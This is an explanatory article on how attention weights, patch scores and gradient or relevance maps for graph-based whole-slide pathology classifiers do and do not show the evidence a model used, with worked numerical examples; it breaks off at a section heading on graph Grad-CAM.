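# Explaining graph-based pathology classifiers: attention pooling and attribution maps as evidence for pathologists

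## From a glass slide to a graph and a prediction

A graph-based pathology classifier is a model that diagnoses a digitised tissue slide by dividing it into small pieces, linking each piece to its neighbours, and computing one prediction from the resulting network. Developers usually show pathologists the prediction with an attribution map, a coloured overlay that shows the estimated contribution of each piece to the prediction. On a lymph node slide, the map might colour a small nest of tumour cells red and the rest of the node blue. The prediction is only a class name and a probability, so the map is often the only visible reason a pathologist has to accept or reject it. The map's value as evidence depends partly on the steps that turn the glass slide into a prediction.

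### Slides, patches and labels

Pathologists examine a thin slice of tissue, stained so that nuclei and the material around them take different colours. Close up, they judge single cells, looking at how large and irregular the nuclei are and how many cells are dividing. From further away, they judge architecture, such as whether the cells still form glands and where the tumour meets the surrounding tissue. *A graph-transformer for whole slide image classification* (Zheng, Gindra and colleagues, 2022) describes pathologists panning and zooming, using the close view for regional detail and the wide view to estimate the disease overall. Some diagnoses depend heavily on how cells are arranged. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (Li and Su, 2026) gives the examples of Gleason grading in prostate cancer, which depends on gland formation, and breast cancer subtyping, which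 separates ductal growth from cells in single-file strands.

A scanner turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image, often with billions of pixels. *Artificial Intelligence for Digital and Computational Pathology* (Song, Jaume and colleagues, 2024) estimates that such an image can be 100,000 times as large as the 256-by-256-pixel photographs commonly used to train image networks. Software therefore discards the empty glass and cuts the tissue into patches, small squares that the model handles as single units. At ×40 magnification, a pixel covers about 0.25 micrometres and the nuclei are sharp, but a patch shows little of its surroundings. At ×5, a pixel covers about 2 micrometres and the tissue architecture is visible, but the detail of the nuclei is lost. In the hospital slides used in *Benchmarking Embedding Aggregation Methods in Computational Pathology* (Chen, Campanella and colleagues,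 2024), the number of patches per slide ranged from 13 to more than 45,000.

Training requires labels, and a hospital archive usually has one per slide, the diagnosis in the report. Outlining the relevant tissue by hand on thousands of slides takes too long. For some targets, such as a patient's response to a drug, it isn't possible because pathologists have little idea which patches are predictive. Giving every patch the slide's label works when tumour fills the slide, but most of the labels are wrong when a metastasis occupies one corner of a lymph node.

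The usual solution is multiple instance learning (MIL), in which the model trains on the whole set of patches and only the set has a label. In the original version, a set is positive if at least one member is positive. Current pathology models need a looser assumption because they also predict cancer subtypes, survival times and gene activity. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that some unknown function connects the patches to the label. Under this assumption, the training data contain no correct answer for any single patch, so they can't be used to check an attribution map.

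### From patches to a graph

A pretrained network called a patch encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, called its features. A typical list has 1,024 numbers, which compresses a 256-by-256 patch by a factor of around 200. Training the encoder together with the rest of the model would require more memory than ordinary hardware has, so most developers use an existing encoder unchanged. UNI, a widely used encoder, was trained on more than 100 million patches. UNI2 and Virchow2 are newer.

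The unchanged encoder also limits what a map can show. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues note that a patch-level map needs to explain only the part of the model after the encoder. Such a map can mark a patch as important but cannot show whether the nuclei, the connective tissue or the tint of the stain made it so.

A tissue graph can use patches as nodes, with edges joining nodes that lie close together. Zheng and colleagues connect each patch to the patches that touch it, including diagonally, so each node has at most eight neighbours. Other graphs use cells as nodes. In *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020) detect nuclei with a program, then compute features from a 72 by 72 pixel window around each one. They join each nucleus to its five nearest neighbours and delete edges longer than 50 pixels (12.5 micrometres). Their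 graphs cover selected regions of a slide. A whole slide can hold several million nuclei, and graphs that large are still hard to process.

A slide does not prove that neighbouring cells interact. *Graph neural networks in histopathology* (Brussee, Buzzanca and colleagues, 2025), a review of 204 papers, calls edges drawn from proximity alone "somewhat arbitrary" and warns that how edges are drawn has a large effect on what the network learns. An edge is therefore a modelling decision, and a map that highlights a group of cells joined by edges is not evidence that those cells are biologically connected.

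The next step, message passing, updates each node's features with those of its neighbours. Jaume and colleagues use a simple form:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\left(h_v^{(l)} + \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the features of node $v$ after $l$ rounds, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The model averages the neighbours' features, adds the average to the node's own features, and passes the sum through a small network with learned weights (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP). It uses the same weights at every node, then repeats the procedure with new weights. Other schemes differ mainly in how they weight the neighbours.

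Each round of message passing widens the area that a node's features describe. On a patch grid with eight neighbours, one round covers a block of three by three patches, and two rounds cover five by five. With 256-pixel patches at ×20, the larger block is roughly 0.6 millimetres across. A patch may therefore receive a high score because of nearby tissue, even if a pathologist would find nothing remarkable in the patch itself. Models that pool separate patches do not have this complication, so favourable tests of maps on those models do not show that maps are reliable for graph models.

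After the last round the graph still has thousands of nodes, but the model has to make one prediction for the whole slide. A pooling step therefore combines the node features into a single list. Jaume and colleagues take the plain average. Many other models use attention pooling, a weighted average with learned weights, as described in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018). A final classifier converts the pooled features into one raw score per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

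### What the graph is meant to add

Without edges, the patches form an unordered set. A model that pools this set without information on position gives the same prediction however the patches are rearranged. It can measure how much tumour and connective tissue the slide contains, and how many immune cells, but it can't measure any arrangement larger than a patch. Edges give the model information about this larger arrangement, which Gleason grading seems to require.

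A graph gives a model access to how patches are arranged, but the evidence that trained models use this arrangement is weaker than one might expect. In 2024 Chen and colleagues compared ten ways of combining patches on nine clinical datasets. One of the ten, PatchGCN, joins adjacent patches into a graph. It did well on some tasks, but no method consistently beat plain attention pooling, and spatial information had "yet to yield the expected gains". Some newer results are more favourable. *MMSF* (2026) reports that adding a graph branch improved accuracy on lung cancer subtyping and on lymph node metastases. But better accuracy alone does not show that the model uses arrangement, because an extra branch also gives it more capacity to learn from the patches themselves.

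A more direct test is to shuffle the patches' positions while keeping their features, rebuild the graph and run the trained model again. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis*, did this with PatchGCN on prostate grading. Its AUC, which measures how well a model separates classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), fell by only 0.0147, and the predicted class changed on 3.2% of slides. For a model they had trained specifically to use the graph, the AUC fell by 0.0374 and the predicted class changed on 7.8% of slides. Shuffling leaves some tissue architecture intact, since a patch about 0.13 millimetres wide can contain a small gland or part of a large one. Even so, PatchGCN's performance on this task appears to depend mostly on which patches a slide contains, and little on where they lie.

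Li and colleagues suspect that the training process limits what the graph branch learns. Composition is easy to learn and quickly reduces the prediction error, so only small corrections remain for the graph branch. They tested this idea on artificial sets of 50 digit images, where both classes contained the same mix of digits and differed only in whether the odd ones were clustered. Attention pooling scored an AUC of 0.505, no better than guessing. A model with a graph branch reached 0.684 when all its parts trained together, and 0.987 when the composition part trained first and then stayed fixed. The same schedule gave a much smaller gain on real slides, and part of that gain came from added capacity. On prostate grading, the AUC was 0.9027 for the composition part alone, 0.9289 with an extra attention branch that used no positions, and 0.9426 for the full model.

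A model's use of a graph does not justify interpreting its map in terms of tissue architecture. When the map highlights a gland, the model may have responded to the gland's structure, or only to a familiar texture in several patches.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Developers compute the maps in several ways. An attention map colours each node by its weight in the pooling step. A patch-score map colours each node by a class probability or score that the model computes for its patch. Gradient and relevance methods, such as Zheng and colleagues' GraphCAM, work backwards through the network from the model's output for one class to assign each node a share of that output.

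A map produced by any method can be judged on its faithfulness and its plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes this distinction for language software, but it applies to any model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing people find it, which for a slide means how well it agrees with what a pathologist considers relevant. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "causal validity" and "causability".

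Suppose a classifier is trained on slides from two hospitals that use different makes of scanner, with most of the cancer slides coming from the first hospital and most of the benign slides from the second. Each scanner leaves a slight trace in the features of every patch, and the classifier can separate the two classes by that trace alone. Its attention weights may still be highest on the tumour, because tumour patches differ strongly from their surroundings. The attention map then outlines the tumour correctly and a pathologist approves it, even though the model would have predicted cancer with the tumour cut out of the image. The model may well also predict cancer for a benign slide from the first hospital's scanner.

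The hospitals in this example are invented, but real encoders do leave a trace of the hospital in their features. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a study in which researchers could predict which hospital a slide came from with 93–99% accuracy for nine of ten patch encoders. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) still found scanner bias in newer encoders. A standard accuracy figure may not reveal the problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same slides went through different scanners, and the reliability of the predicted probabilities shifted while the AUC stayed largely stable. These studies concern encoders, not graphs, but the finding should carry over because graph models start from the same features, and averaging a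 patch with neighbours that carry the same trace does not remove it.

A pathologist cannot detect the fault by studying the map. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, since they would not need it if they already understood the model. They also advise asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs.

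### What people use the maps for

A pathologist may use a map to check a single diagnosis. This requires some assurance that this particular map is faithful, and a good average over a test set gives only part of that assurance. Only studies of pathologists can settle whether maps improve diagnoses, but such studies provide little evidence about faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

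Developers also use maps to find faults in a model, such as reliance on pen marks, tissue folds or the scanner. Plausibility is a poor guide for this purpose, because a method that outlined the tumour on every slide would hide the errors they are looking for. They need maps that stay faithful when the prediction is wrong, and they need to follow up what the maps suggest. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) regard Grad-CAM, a common gradient method, as a measurement tool rather than an explanation. They treat an explanation as a claim about what the model relies on, which the developer then tries to refute with further experiments on the slide.

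Maps are harder to check when researchers are looking for new tissue markers. They train a model to predict something that pathologists cannot read from a slide, such as a gene-expression signature linked to immunotherapy response, and then study the tissue that the map highlights. Pathologists cannot mark the correct regions for comparison. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, the habit of reading a map to fit one's expectations. Researchers need a faithful map, but they also need an independent measurement of the highlighted tissue, such as gene activity recorded at the same spot, because a model can base its predictions on tissue that merely accompanies the marker.

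## What attention weights and patch scores measure

Many attribution maps for slide models show attention weights, because the model already computes them to make its prediction. The weights describe exactly how the model averages thousands of patches into a single slide summary. The classifier then uses that summary to make the prediction, so a patch with a large weight may still have little effect on the result.

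### How attention pooling works

*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* proposed attention pooling as a compromise between two designs. Some MIL models classify every patch and then combine the patch scores, for instance by taking the highest. This scores each patch, but the patch classifier has no patch labels to learn from, and its errors carry over into the slide prediction. Other models pool the patch features and classify the slide once. They tend to predict better but produce no patch scores. Attention pooling also classifies the slide once, but it assigns a weight to each patch.

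A small network, the scorer, first gives each patch $k$ with features $h_k$ a raw score:

$$e_k = w^\top \tanh(V h_k)$$

The matrix $V$ and the vector $w$ are learned. A softmax then turns the raw scores into weights that are all positive and sum to 1, and the weights give the slide summary $z$:

$$a_k = \frac{\exp(e_k)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}, \qquad z = \sum_k a_k h_k$$

The classifier computes the logits from $z$. A common variant, gated attention, multiplies the tanh term by a second learned term between 0 and 1, because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, which could limit what the scorer learns.

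Training adjusts the scorer and the classifier together to reduce only the error on the slide label. The paper calls the weights a proxy for patch scores and says that in a positive slide they should ideally be high on the positive patches, but the formulas don't enforce this.

The softmax also makes every weight relative to the other patches on the slide. Adding the same constant to all raw scores does not change the weights, and adding more tissue to the slide lowers the weight of every patch already there. A weight of 0.001 is ten times the average on a slide with 10,000 patches, where the average is 0.0001, but below average on a biopsy with 800 patches, where the average is 0.00125.

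### From weights to a heatmap

Many published heatmaps follow the approach of CLAM, a widely used slide model without a graph. In *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images*, Lu, Williamson and colleagues (2020) gave each class its own set of attention weights and its own linear classifier. To draw a map, they convert the raw attention scores for the predicted class to percentiles, from 0 for the least attended patch to 1 for the most attended. They color high percentiles red and low ones blue. For a smoother map, they cut patches that overlap by up to 95% and average the scores where they overlap.

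Percentiles keep the order of the patches' weights but not the size of the differences between them. On a slide with 10,000 patches, the 1,000 above the 90th percentile are always coloured red, whether their weights are a hundred times the average or one per cent above it, and even if the slide contains no tumour.

Attention can be nearly flat in practice. In the model used in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026), a function limits each raw score to between 0 and 1 before the softmax, so the largest weight on a slide is less than 2.72 times the smallest. The slide summary therefore can't be very far from a plain average, but a percentile map of the same weights would still run from deep blue to deep red. A colour scale that shows each weight as a multiple of the average weight would avoid exaggerating the differences.

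Lu and colleagues warn that the scores are relative and that the maps don't outline tumour exactly. But they also label red as "positive evidence" and blue as "negative evidence", which is a stronger claim. CLAM's training partly supports this claim. For each training slide, an extra layer learns to separate the eight most attended patches for the true class from the eight least attended, treating them as positive and negative examples. If the classes are mutually exclusive cancer subtypes, the most attended patches for the wrong classes also serve as negative examples. However, these patch labels come from the attention scores, so the extra training can't correct attention that is concentrated on the wrong tissue.

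High attention does not establish that a patch is abnormal, because, as Hashimoto and colleagues point out, staining artefacts and dataset biases can also raise it. They propose a statistical test that compares each high-attention patch with normal tissue. They find similar patches in a normal reference set, choose a representative one, and test whether the two differ by more than chance would explain. An ordinary test would raise too many false alarms, because they select the patch for its high attention and the reference for its similarity to that patch. Their p-values correct for both selections. A patch that passes the test is unlike normal tissue, but it could have pushed the prediction in either direction.

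These models have no graph. The arithmetic of softmax and percentiles nevertheless carries over to any graph model that pools its nodes by attention.

### Attention and contribution

If the classifier is linear with zero bias, it is possible to say exactly how much each patch adds to the logit. Let $c$ be the classifier's weights for one class. Then

$$\text{logit} = c^\top z = \sum_k a_k \,(c^\top h_k) = \sum_k a_k s_k$$

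where $s_k$ is the class score of patch $k$. Each patch contributes its attention multiplied by its class score. Suppose a slide has only three patches, and a logit above 0 means cancer:

| Patch | Attention | Class score | Contribution to the logit | Logit after removing the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +5 | +1.00 | −0.16 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.07 | 2.67 |
| C | 0.1 | −2 | −0.20 | 1.19 |

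The three contributions add up to a logit of 0.87, so the model predicts cancer. An attention map would show B as the most important patch, although A supplies nearly all the evidence and removing A reverses the prediction.

Removing B raises the model's confidence, even though B's contribution is positive, because the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1 and A's share rises from 0.2 to 0.67. In general, removing patch $k$ changes the logit from $s$ to $(s - a_k s_k)/(1 - a_k)$, which is higher than $s$ whenever $s_k$ is below $s$. Here, B's score of 0.1 is below the slide's logit of 0.87. A patch's contribution therefore differs from the effect of removing it, and a map's label should identify which one it shows.

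CLAM's classifiers are linear, so the product of attention and class score can be obtained for every CLAM model with almost no extra computation, but the usual heatmap leaves out the class score. Many other models have a non-linear classifier, so there is no single obvious way to split the logit into patch contributions. Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) note in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* that patches with low attention can still contribute substantially in such models.

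*Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues) sets out the main objections to treating a patch's attention weight as its contribution to the prediction. Attention weights have no sign, so a benign gland that resembles cancer may get a large weight because it is good evidence against cancer, and it will look the same on the map as a tumour. In a model with one set of weights for all classes, attention also can't show which class a patch supports. CLAM's separate weights for each class solve this second problem but not fully the first. Finally, the model computes attention before classification, so the weights miss any interaction between patches in a non-linear classifier. For example, two tumour patches with moderate attention might together decide the prediction when neither would alone.

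### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers working on text had the same argument earlier. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could leave a prediction almost unchanged. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that attention often missed the inputs that mattered most to a decision. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each text, without any trained model producing them. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second does not refute the first. Hashimoto and colleagues cite all three papers as grounds for doubting attention, although the last is largely a defence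 of it.

Different attention weights can give the same prediction for a slide, and this is easy to prove. In the three-patch example, weights of 0.41 for A, 0 for B and 0.59 for C also give a logit of 0.87, even though B, the most attended patch, now gets no attention. On a real slide, the entire summary $z$ can also stay the same. With 10,000 patches and 512 features, keeping every feature and the total weight fixed imposes 513 conditions on 10,000 weights. That leaves at least 9,487 independent ways to shift the weights without changing the prediction.

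The reply still applies here, perhaps more strongly than it did for text. A scorer applies one formula to every patch on every slide, so it gives nearly identical patches nearly identical weights and could not produce most of those alternatives. The proof shows that the prediction does not determine the weights, but it does not show that the actual weights misdescribe how the model averaged the patches.

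The text classifiers in this dispute usually mixed each word's features with those of the surrounding words before computing attention, so a weight on one position was not a weight on one word. A slide model without a graph avoids this problem when each patch's features come from that patch alone. A graph model has the same problem because message passing mixes patch features before pooling. The objections about sign and class apply to every slide model, since the reply does not address them.

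### Scoring one patch at a time

A simple way to get a score with a sign and a class for each patch is to run the trained model on that patch alone, as if it were a whole slide. The softmax over one patch always gives a weight of 1, so the output is the patch's own class score. In the example, these scores are +5, +0.1 and −2, and patch A correctly stands out. But the method ignores attention, so a patch with a score of +5 and an attention weight close to 0 would look decisive on the map while adding almost nothing to the slide's logit.

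In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) compared attention with single-patch scores on sets of digit images, where the rule behind each label is known. In one task, the label depends on whether the set contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. They used AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, to measure how well each method ranked the relevant digits, with 100 as a perfect score. For digits that supported the label, attention scored 86.8 and single-patch scores achieved 87.9. When they averaged the results for supporting and contradicting digits, attention fell to 53.1, while single-patch scores were almost unchanged at 87.7.

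The drop occurred because the comparison treated low attention as contradicting evidence, which is also how CLAM's colour scale presents it. Low attention mostly means that the scorer gave a patch little weight, whatever the patch contained. The experiment used neither slides nor a graph, but the comparison failed because attention weights don't distinguish supporting from contradicting evidence, and adding a graph does not change that.

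Chraki and colleagues try to map the contradicting evidence by training a second set of attention weights, which must stay close to the first set but lead to a different prediction. On the same task, their model scored 89.7 for the two kinds of evidence together. The method changes how the model trains, so it can't explain a classifier that a laboratory already uses.

*Beyond attention* (Bonnaffé, Hamdy and colleagues, 2023) combines attention with patch predictions in prediction-attention-weighted (PAW) maps. A PAW map shows the predicted probabilities of the quarter of a slide's patches with the highest attention and leaves the rest blank. Despite the name, the method does not multiply attention by probability. In the three-patch example, a PAW map would show B with its score of +0.1 and hide A.

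The probabilities in a PAW map also come from a separate patch classifier, trained on the 16 most attended patches of each slide, so they do not measure how much each patch contributed to the slide prediction. The maps are more useful for distinguishing kinds of highly attended tissue. On prostate slides, they separated highly attended tumour from highly attended benign tissue, which an attention map would colour alike. For a model trained to predict recurrence after surgery, the high-scoring patches on one slide lay mostly in the connective tissue beside the tumour. The paper presents this as a reason to study non-cancer cells in prognosis, but the evidence is thin because it comes from a single slide and the model had a test AUC of only 0.68.

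### Making the contributions add up

Additive MIL changes the model so that each patch has an exact contribution, even with a non-linear classifier. A standard model averages the patches and then applies its classifier $\psi$. The additive version applies $\psi$ to each weighted patch and then adds the results:

$$\text{standard: } \psi\Big(\sum_k a_k h_k\Big) \qquad \text{additive: } \sum_k \psi(a_k h_k)$$

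An additive map gives every patch one positive or negative number for each class, and the numbers for a class sum exactly to its logit. These numbers are useful for finding a model's faults. Javed and colleagues describe a kidney cancer slide that their model assigned to the wrong subtype. The attention map highlighted a piece of adrenal gland but didn't show why. The additive map showed that the model had counted the gland as evidence for the wrong subtype, while scoring the tumour correctly. On lymph node slides, additive maps traced several false positives to germinal centres, which are normal clusters of immune cells.

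Javed and colleagues also prove that the contributions are proportional to Shapley values. A patch's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over every order in which the patches could be added. The result requires the attention weights to stay fixed as patches are added. The three-patch model is already additive because its classifier is linear, and with fixed weights its Shapley values are the contributions in the table: 1.00, 0.07 and −0.20. If the model recomputes the softmax for each subset of patches, and an empty slide scores 0, the values become 2.97, −0.89 and −1.21, so B's changes from positive to negative. An additive map therefore shows exactly how much each patch added to the sum the model computed for this slide, but it poorly predicts what the model would output if some of the tissue were missing.

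Additivity prevents the classifier from responding fully to combinations of patches. In another of the digit tasks in *CAR-MIL*, a set is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. If each digit made a fixed contribution, the pairs (0, 1) and (2, 3) would each have to total more than some threshold, and the pairs (0, 2) and (1, 3) would each have to total less. But the first two pairs contain the same four digits as the last two, so their combined totals must be equal, and no set of fixed contributions works. Additive MIL gets around this only partly, because its softmax lets one patch alter the weights of the others. In the experiment it reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.857 for ordinary attention pooling and 0.946 for TransMIL, a model in which patches exchange information before pooling.

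On slides, additive models appear to lose little performance. Javed and colleagues, using an encoder trained on everyday photographs, found no overall loss on three datasets. The AUC rose from 0.750 to 0.846 for lymph node metastases and changed by no more than 0.005 for lung and kidney subtypes. With the newer pathology encoder UNI, Chraki and colleagues measured slightly lower AUCs for the additive version, 0.946 against 0.976 on lung subtypes and 0.937 against 0.953 on breast subtypes, but the ranges across runs overlapped. Most of these tasks can be decided from tumour patches alone, and the loss might be larger for a diagnosis that depends on how tissues combine.

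Sun and colleagues limit the role of attention in another way. Their model uses attention to select a fixed number of patches, scores those patches for named tissue features, and predicts from a weighted sum of the scores. Patches outside the selection can't affect the final sum, so the map of selected patches at least shows every patch that contributes to it.

Models that mix patches before pooling can also be additive. Javed and colleagues made TransMIL additive without losing accuracy, and the same change would work for a graph model. The node contributions would still sum to the logit, but each node's features would already include information from its neighbours.

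### Three kinds of attention in graph models

The word "attention" has at least three meanings in graph models, and only one of them is the weight in the final average.

Graph attention networks put attention on the edges. During message passing, node $u$ takes a weighted average of its neighbours' features instead of a plain one. The weight on neighbour $v$ is

$$\alpha_{u,v} = \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(q^\top [W h_u \,\|\, W h_v]\right)\right)}{\sum_{v' \in N(u)} \exp\left(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(q^\top [W h_u \,\|\, W h_{v'}]\right)\right)}$$

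where $q$ and $W$ are learned, the double bar joins two lists of features end to end, and LeakyReLU is a simple function that shrinks negative values. The weights arriving at each node sum to 1. They describe how much $v$ influences $u$, but $u$ itself may not matter to the diagnosis.

Self-attention graph pooling computes an attention score for each node from the features of the node and its neighbours, keeps a set fraction of the nodes, those with the highest scores, and deletes the rest. *Multi-Stain Self-Attention Graph Multiple Instance Learning Pipeline for Histopathology Whole Slide Images* (Gallagher-Syed, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes MUSTANG, a model for rheumatoid arthritis that alternates this pooling with edge attention four times. Each pooling step keeps 80% of the nodes, so about 41% remain at the end. A deleted node has already passed its features to its neighbours,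 so tissue missing from a map of the remaining nodes may still have affected the prediction.

MUSTANG summarises the surviving nodes by their unweighted mean and their maximum, whereas PatchGCN ends with attention pooling, which takes a weighted average. Attention maps from the two models show different quantities, even if they use the same colours.

MUSTANG's edges also differ from those of most tissue graphs because each patch connects to the five patches with the most similar features, which may lie far away or on another slide from the same patient. MUSTANG reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for CLAM. Edge attention did not help in every version of the model tested. With self-attention pooling, it raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.82 to 0.89, but with a simpler way of selecting nodes, it lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.67.

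### A worked case: BioX-CPath

BioX-CPath uses two of these kinds of attention, and Gallagher-Syed, Senior and colleagues (2025) draw biological conclusions from both. They built the model for patients with several slides each. One slide has the standard stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), and the others have stains that mark particular immune cells, such as CD20 for B cells and CD138 for plasma cells. The graph joins patches that are similar or close together, including patches on different slides.

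The model passes messages with edge attention, then applies a step called stain-aware attention pooling. This step scores the nodes, keeps the best 70% or 50% depending on the dataset, and multiplies the features of each remaining node by its score. It then adds up the normalised scores $a'_n$ of all $N_s$ remaining nodes with stain $s$:

$$\alpha_s = \sum_{n=1}^{N_s} a'_n$$

The total $\alpha_s$ is the stain's weight. The model weights each stain's features by $\alpha_s$ and summarises them by their mean and maximum. After four such rounds, another attention layer combines the four summaries, and a classifier makes the prediction. The heatmap shows the node scores, which are updated after each round and rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, so it always uses the full range of colours, as a percentile map does.

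BioX-CPath had an accuracy of 0.90 on arthritis subtypes and 0.84 on Sjögren's disease, an autoimmune disease of the glands. The next best models scored 0.86 and 0.80. The Sjögren's test set had about 19 patients, so the 0.04 gap there amounts to less than one patient.

As evidence that the model had learned relevant biology, the paper compares the stain weights with what is known about each disease. In arthritis with few immune cells, for example, the weights of the B-cell (CD20) and plasma-cell (CD138) stains were lower. This comparison tests plausibility, but because $\alpha_s$ is a sum over a stain's patches, a stain with more patches would get more weight even if attention were perfectly even. In the Sjögren's dataset, patients had on average 650 patches for H&E, 625 for CD3 (T cells), 626 for CD20 and 377 for CD138. The mean weights in the patients with Sjögren's were 0.26, 0.24, 0.23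 and 0.18 respectively, which roughly follow the patch counts.

The paper emphasises that the weight of CD138 was lower in Sjögren's patients (0.18) than in patients with dryness from other causes (0.29). A fifth stain, CD21, may account for part of the difference. The clinic used CD21 only when Sjögren's was suspected and CD20 had already shown clusters of B cells. Its mean weight in the Sjögren's group was 0.21. Because the weights share a fixed total, adding a stain with that weight reduces the others by about 20%, which alone would take CD138 from 0.29 to about 0.23. The model may also have learned to treat the presence of a CD21 slide as a sign of Sjögren's, which the stain weights could not reveal.

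Gallagher-Syed and colleagues average the edge weights for each pair of stains. All ten averages are lower in the more inflamed type of arthritis, and those between different stains fall by about as much as those between patches of the same stain. The most likely reason is that the graphs had more edges per node. The weights arriving at each node sum to 1, so the mean over all edges equals the number of nodes divided by the number of edges. The lower same-stain weights are therefore weak evidence for the paper's interpretation, a shift towards combining information across stains.

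### Scoring a node without its neighbours

In a model without a graph, a single-patch score has a clear meaning because the model processes the patch the same way alone as it does on the slide. In a graph model, a patch scored alone has no neighbours, so message passing adds nothing to its features. Under the update rule of Jaume and colleagues, a node in uniform tissue normally enters the network as its own features plus a neighbour average of about the same size, so an isolated node enters with roughly half the usual input. The network never trained on isolated nodes, so its output for them may be meaningless. Even a sensible output would reflect only the patch's texture and cells, not the arrangement that the graph is meant to capture.

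Another method runs message passing on the whole slide and then applies the classifier to each updated node. With a linear classifier and attention pooling, multiplying these scores by the attention weights gives contributions that sum to the logit. However, each contribution describes a neighbourhood and does not separate the effect of a patch from that of the tissue around it.

Sureka, Patil and colleagues (2020), in *Visualization for Histopathology Images using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, took the opposite approach and removed nodes from the full graph. Their nodes were cell nuclei, about 1,500 per breast cancer image. To get a clearer drop in the predicted probability, they removed each nucleus together with its direct neighbours. Each score therefore applies to a small cluster of cells, although the map colours single nuclei.

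The maps marked the nuclei along the outer edge of the ducts in cancers that had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and nearly all nuclei in invasive cancers, as the researchers expected. Pathologists found that the maps from a version with an attention layer showed these features more clearly. That version classified 90% of the breast images correctly, compared with 92% and 94% for the versions without attention. Its maps explain a different model, so their clarity is not evidence of how the other two reach their predictions.

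## How gradient and relevance methods assign importance to graph nodes

Unlike attention weights, gradient and relevance scores can be positive or negative and specific to a class, and they don't require a model that pools by attention. But the two kinds of method measure different quantities, and in a graph model the scores also depend on how far back through the network the calculation goes. A map computed from the features before message passing can highlight different patches from one computed after it.

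### Before and after message passing

A graph of three patches is enough to show the problem. The patches form a chain, a–b–c, and each has a single feature, such as the amount of tumour, with values 3, 0 and 0. One round of message passing replaces each node's value with the average of its own value and its neighbours' values. The model outputs the mean of the three results.

Node a has one neighbour, so its new value is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Node b has two, so its new value is (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1. Node c stays at 0. The output is the mean of these values, (1.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.83. All of this output comes from the tumour in a, since the other patches contain none.

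The gradient for an input is the change in the output per unit change in that input, with everything else fixed. Half of node a's feature goes into a's new value and a third goes into node b's. The mean then divides both by three, so the gradient for a is (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.28. Multiplying this by the feature value of 3 gives 0.83, which is the whole output.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw feature | 3 | 0 | 0 |
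| Value after message passing | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the output, computed after message passing | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Gradient at the raw features | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times raw feature | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

A map computed after message passing gives b 40% of the credit, although b contains no tumour. The arithmetic is correct, because b's updated value supplies 0.33 of the output, but it is a mistake to show that credit on b's patch when the value came from a neighbouring patch. The plain gradient ranks b highest because b has the most neighbours, so extra tumour there would raise the output most. This ranking reflects the model's sensitivity and would be the same if the tumour were in c.

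Attention maps have the same problem when the model pools after message passing, as PatchGCN does. Suppose the attention scorer in this example uses each node's updated value as its raw score. The softmax then gives weights of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. Patches b and c are identical, but b gets almost three times the attention because it lies beside the tumour. After a second round of averaging, the node values would be 1.25, 0.83 and 0.5, and c would be coloured too.

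On a slide, this spreading would appear as a halo of colour around the tumour. A pathologist might take it for an error, or for a sign that the model has found something in the surrounding tissue, and couldn't tell which from the map alone. The map's label should therefore state the layer at which the developer computed it. If the map is meant to show where the evidence is, the developer should continue the calculation back to the raw patch features.

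Even then, a patch with a score of zero can affect the output. Gradient times input gives b a score of exactly 0, but deleting b from the graph raises the output from 0.83 to 1.5, because a no longer has a neighbour to dilute its value.

### Graph Grad-CAM

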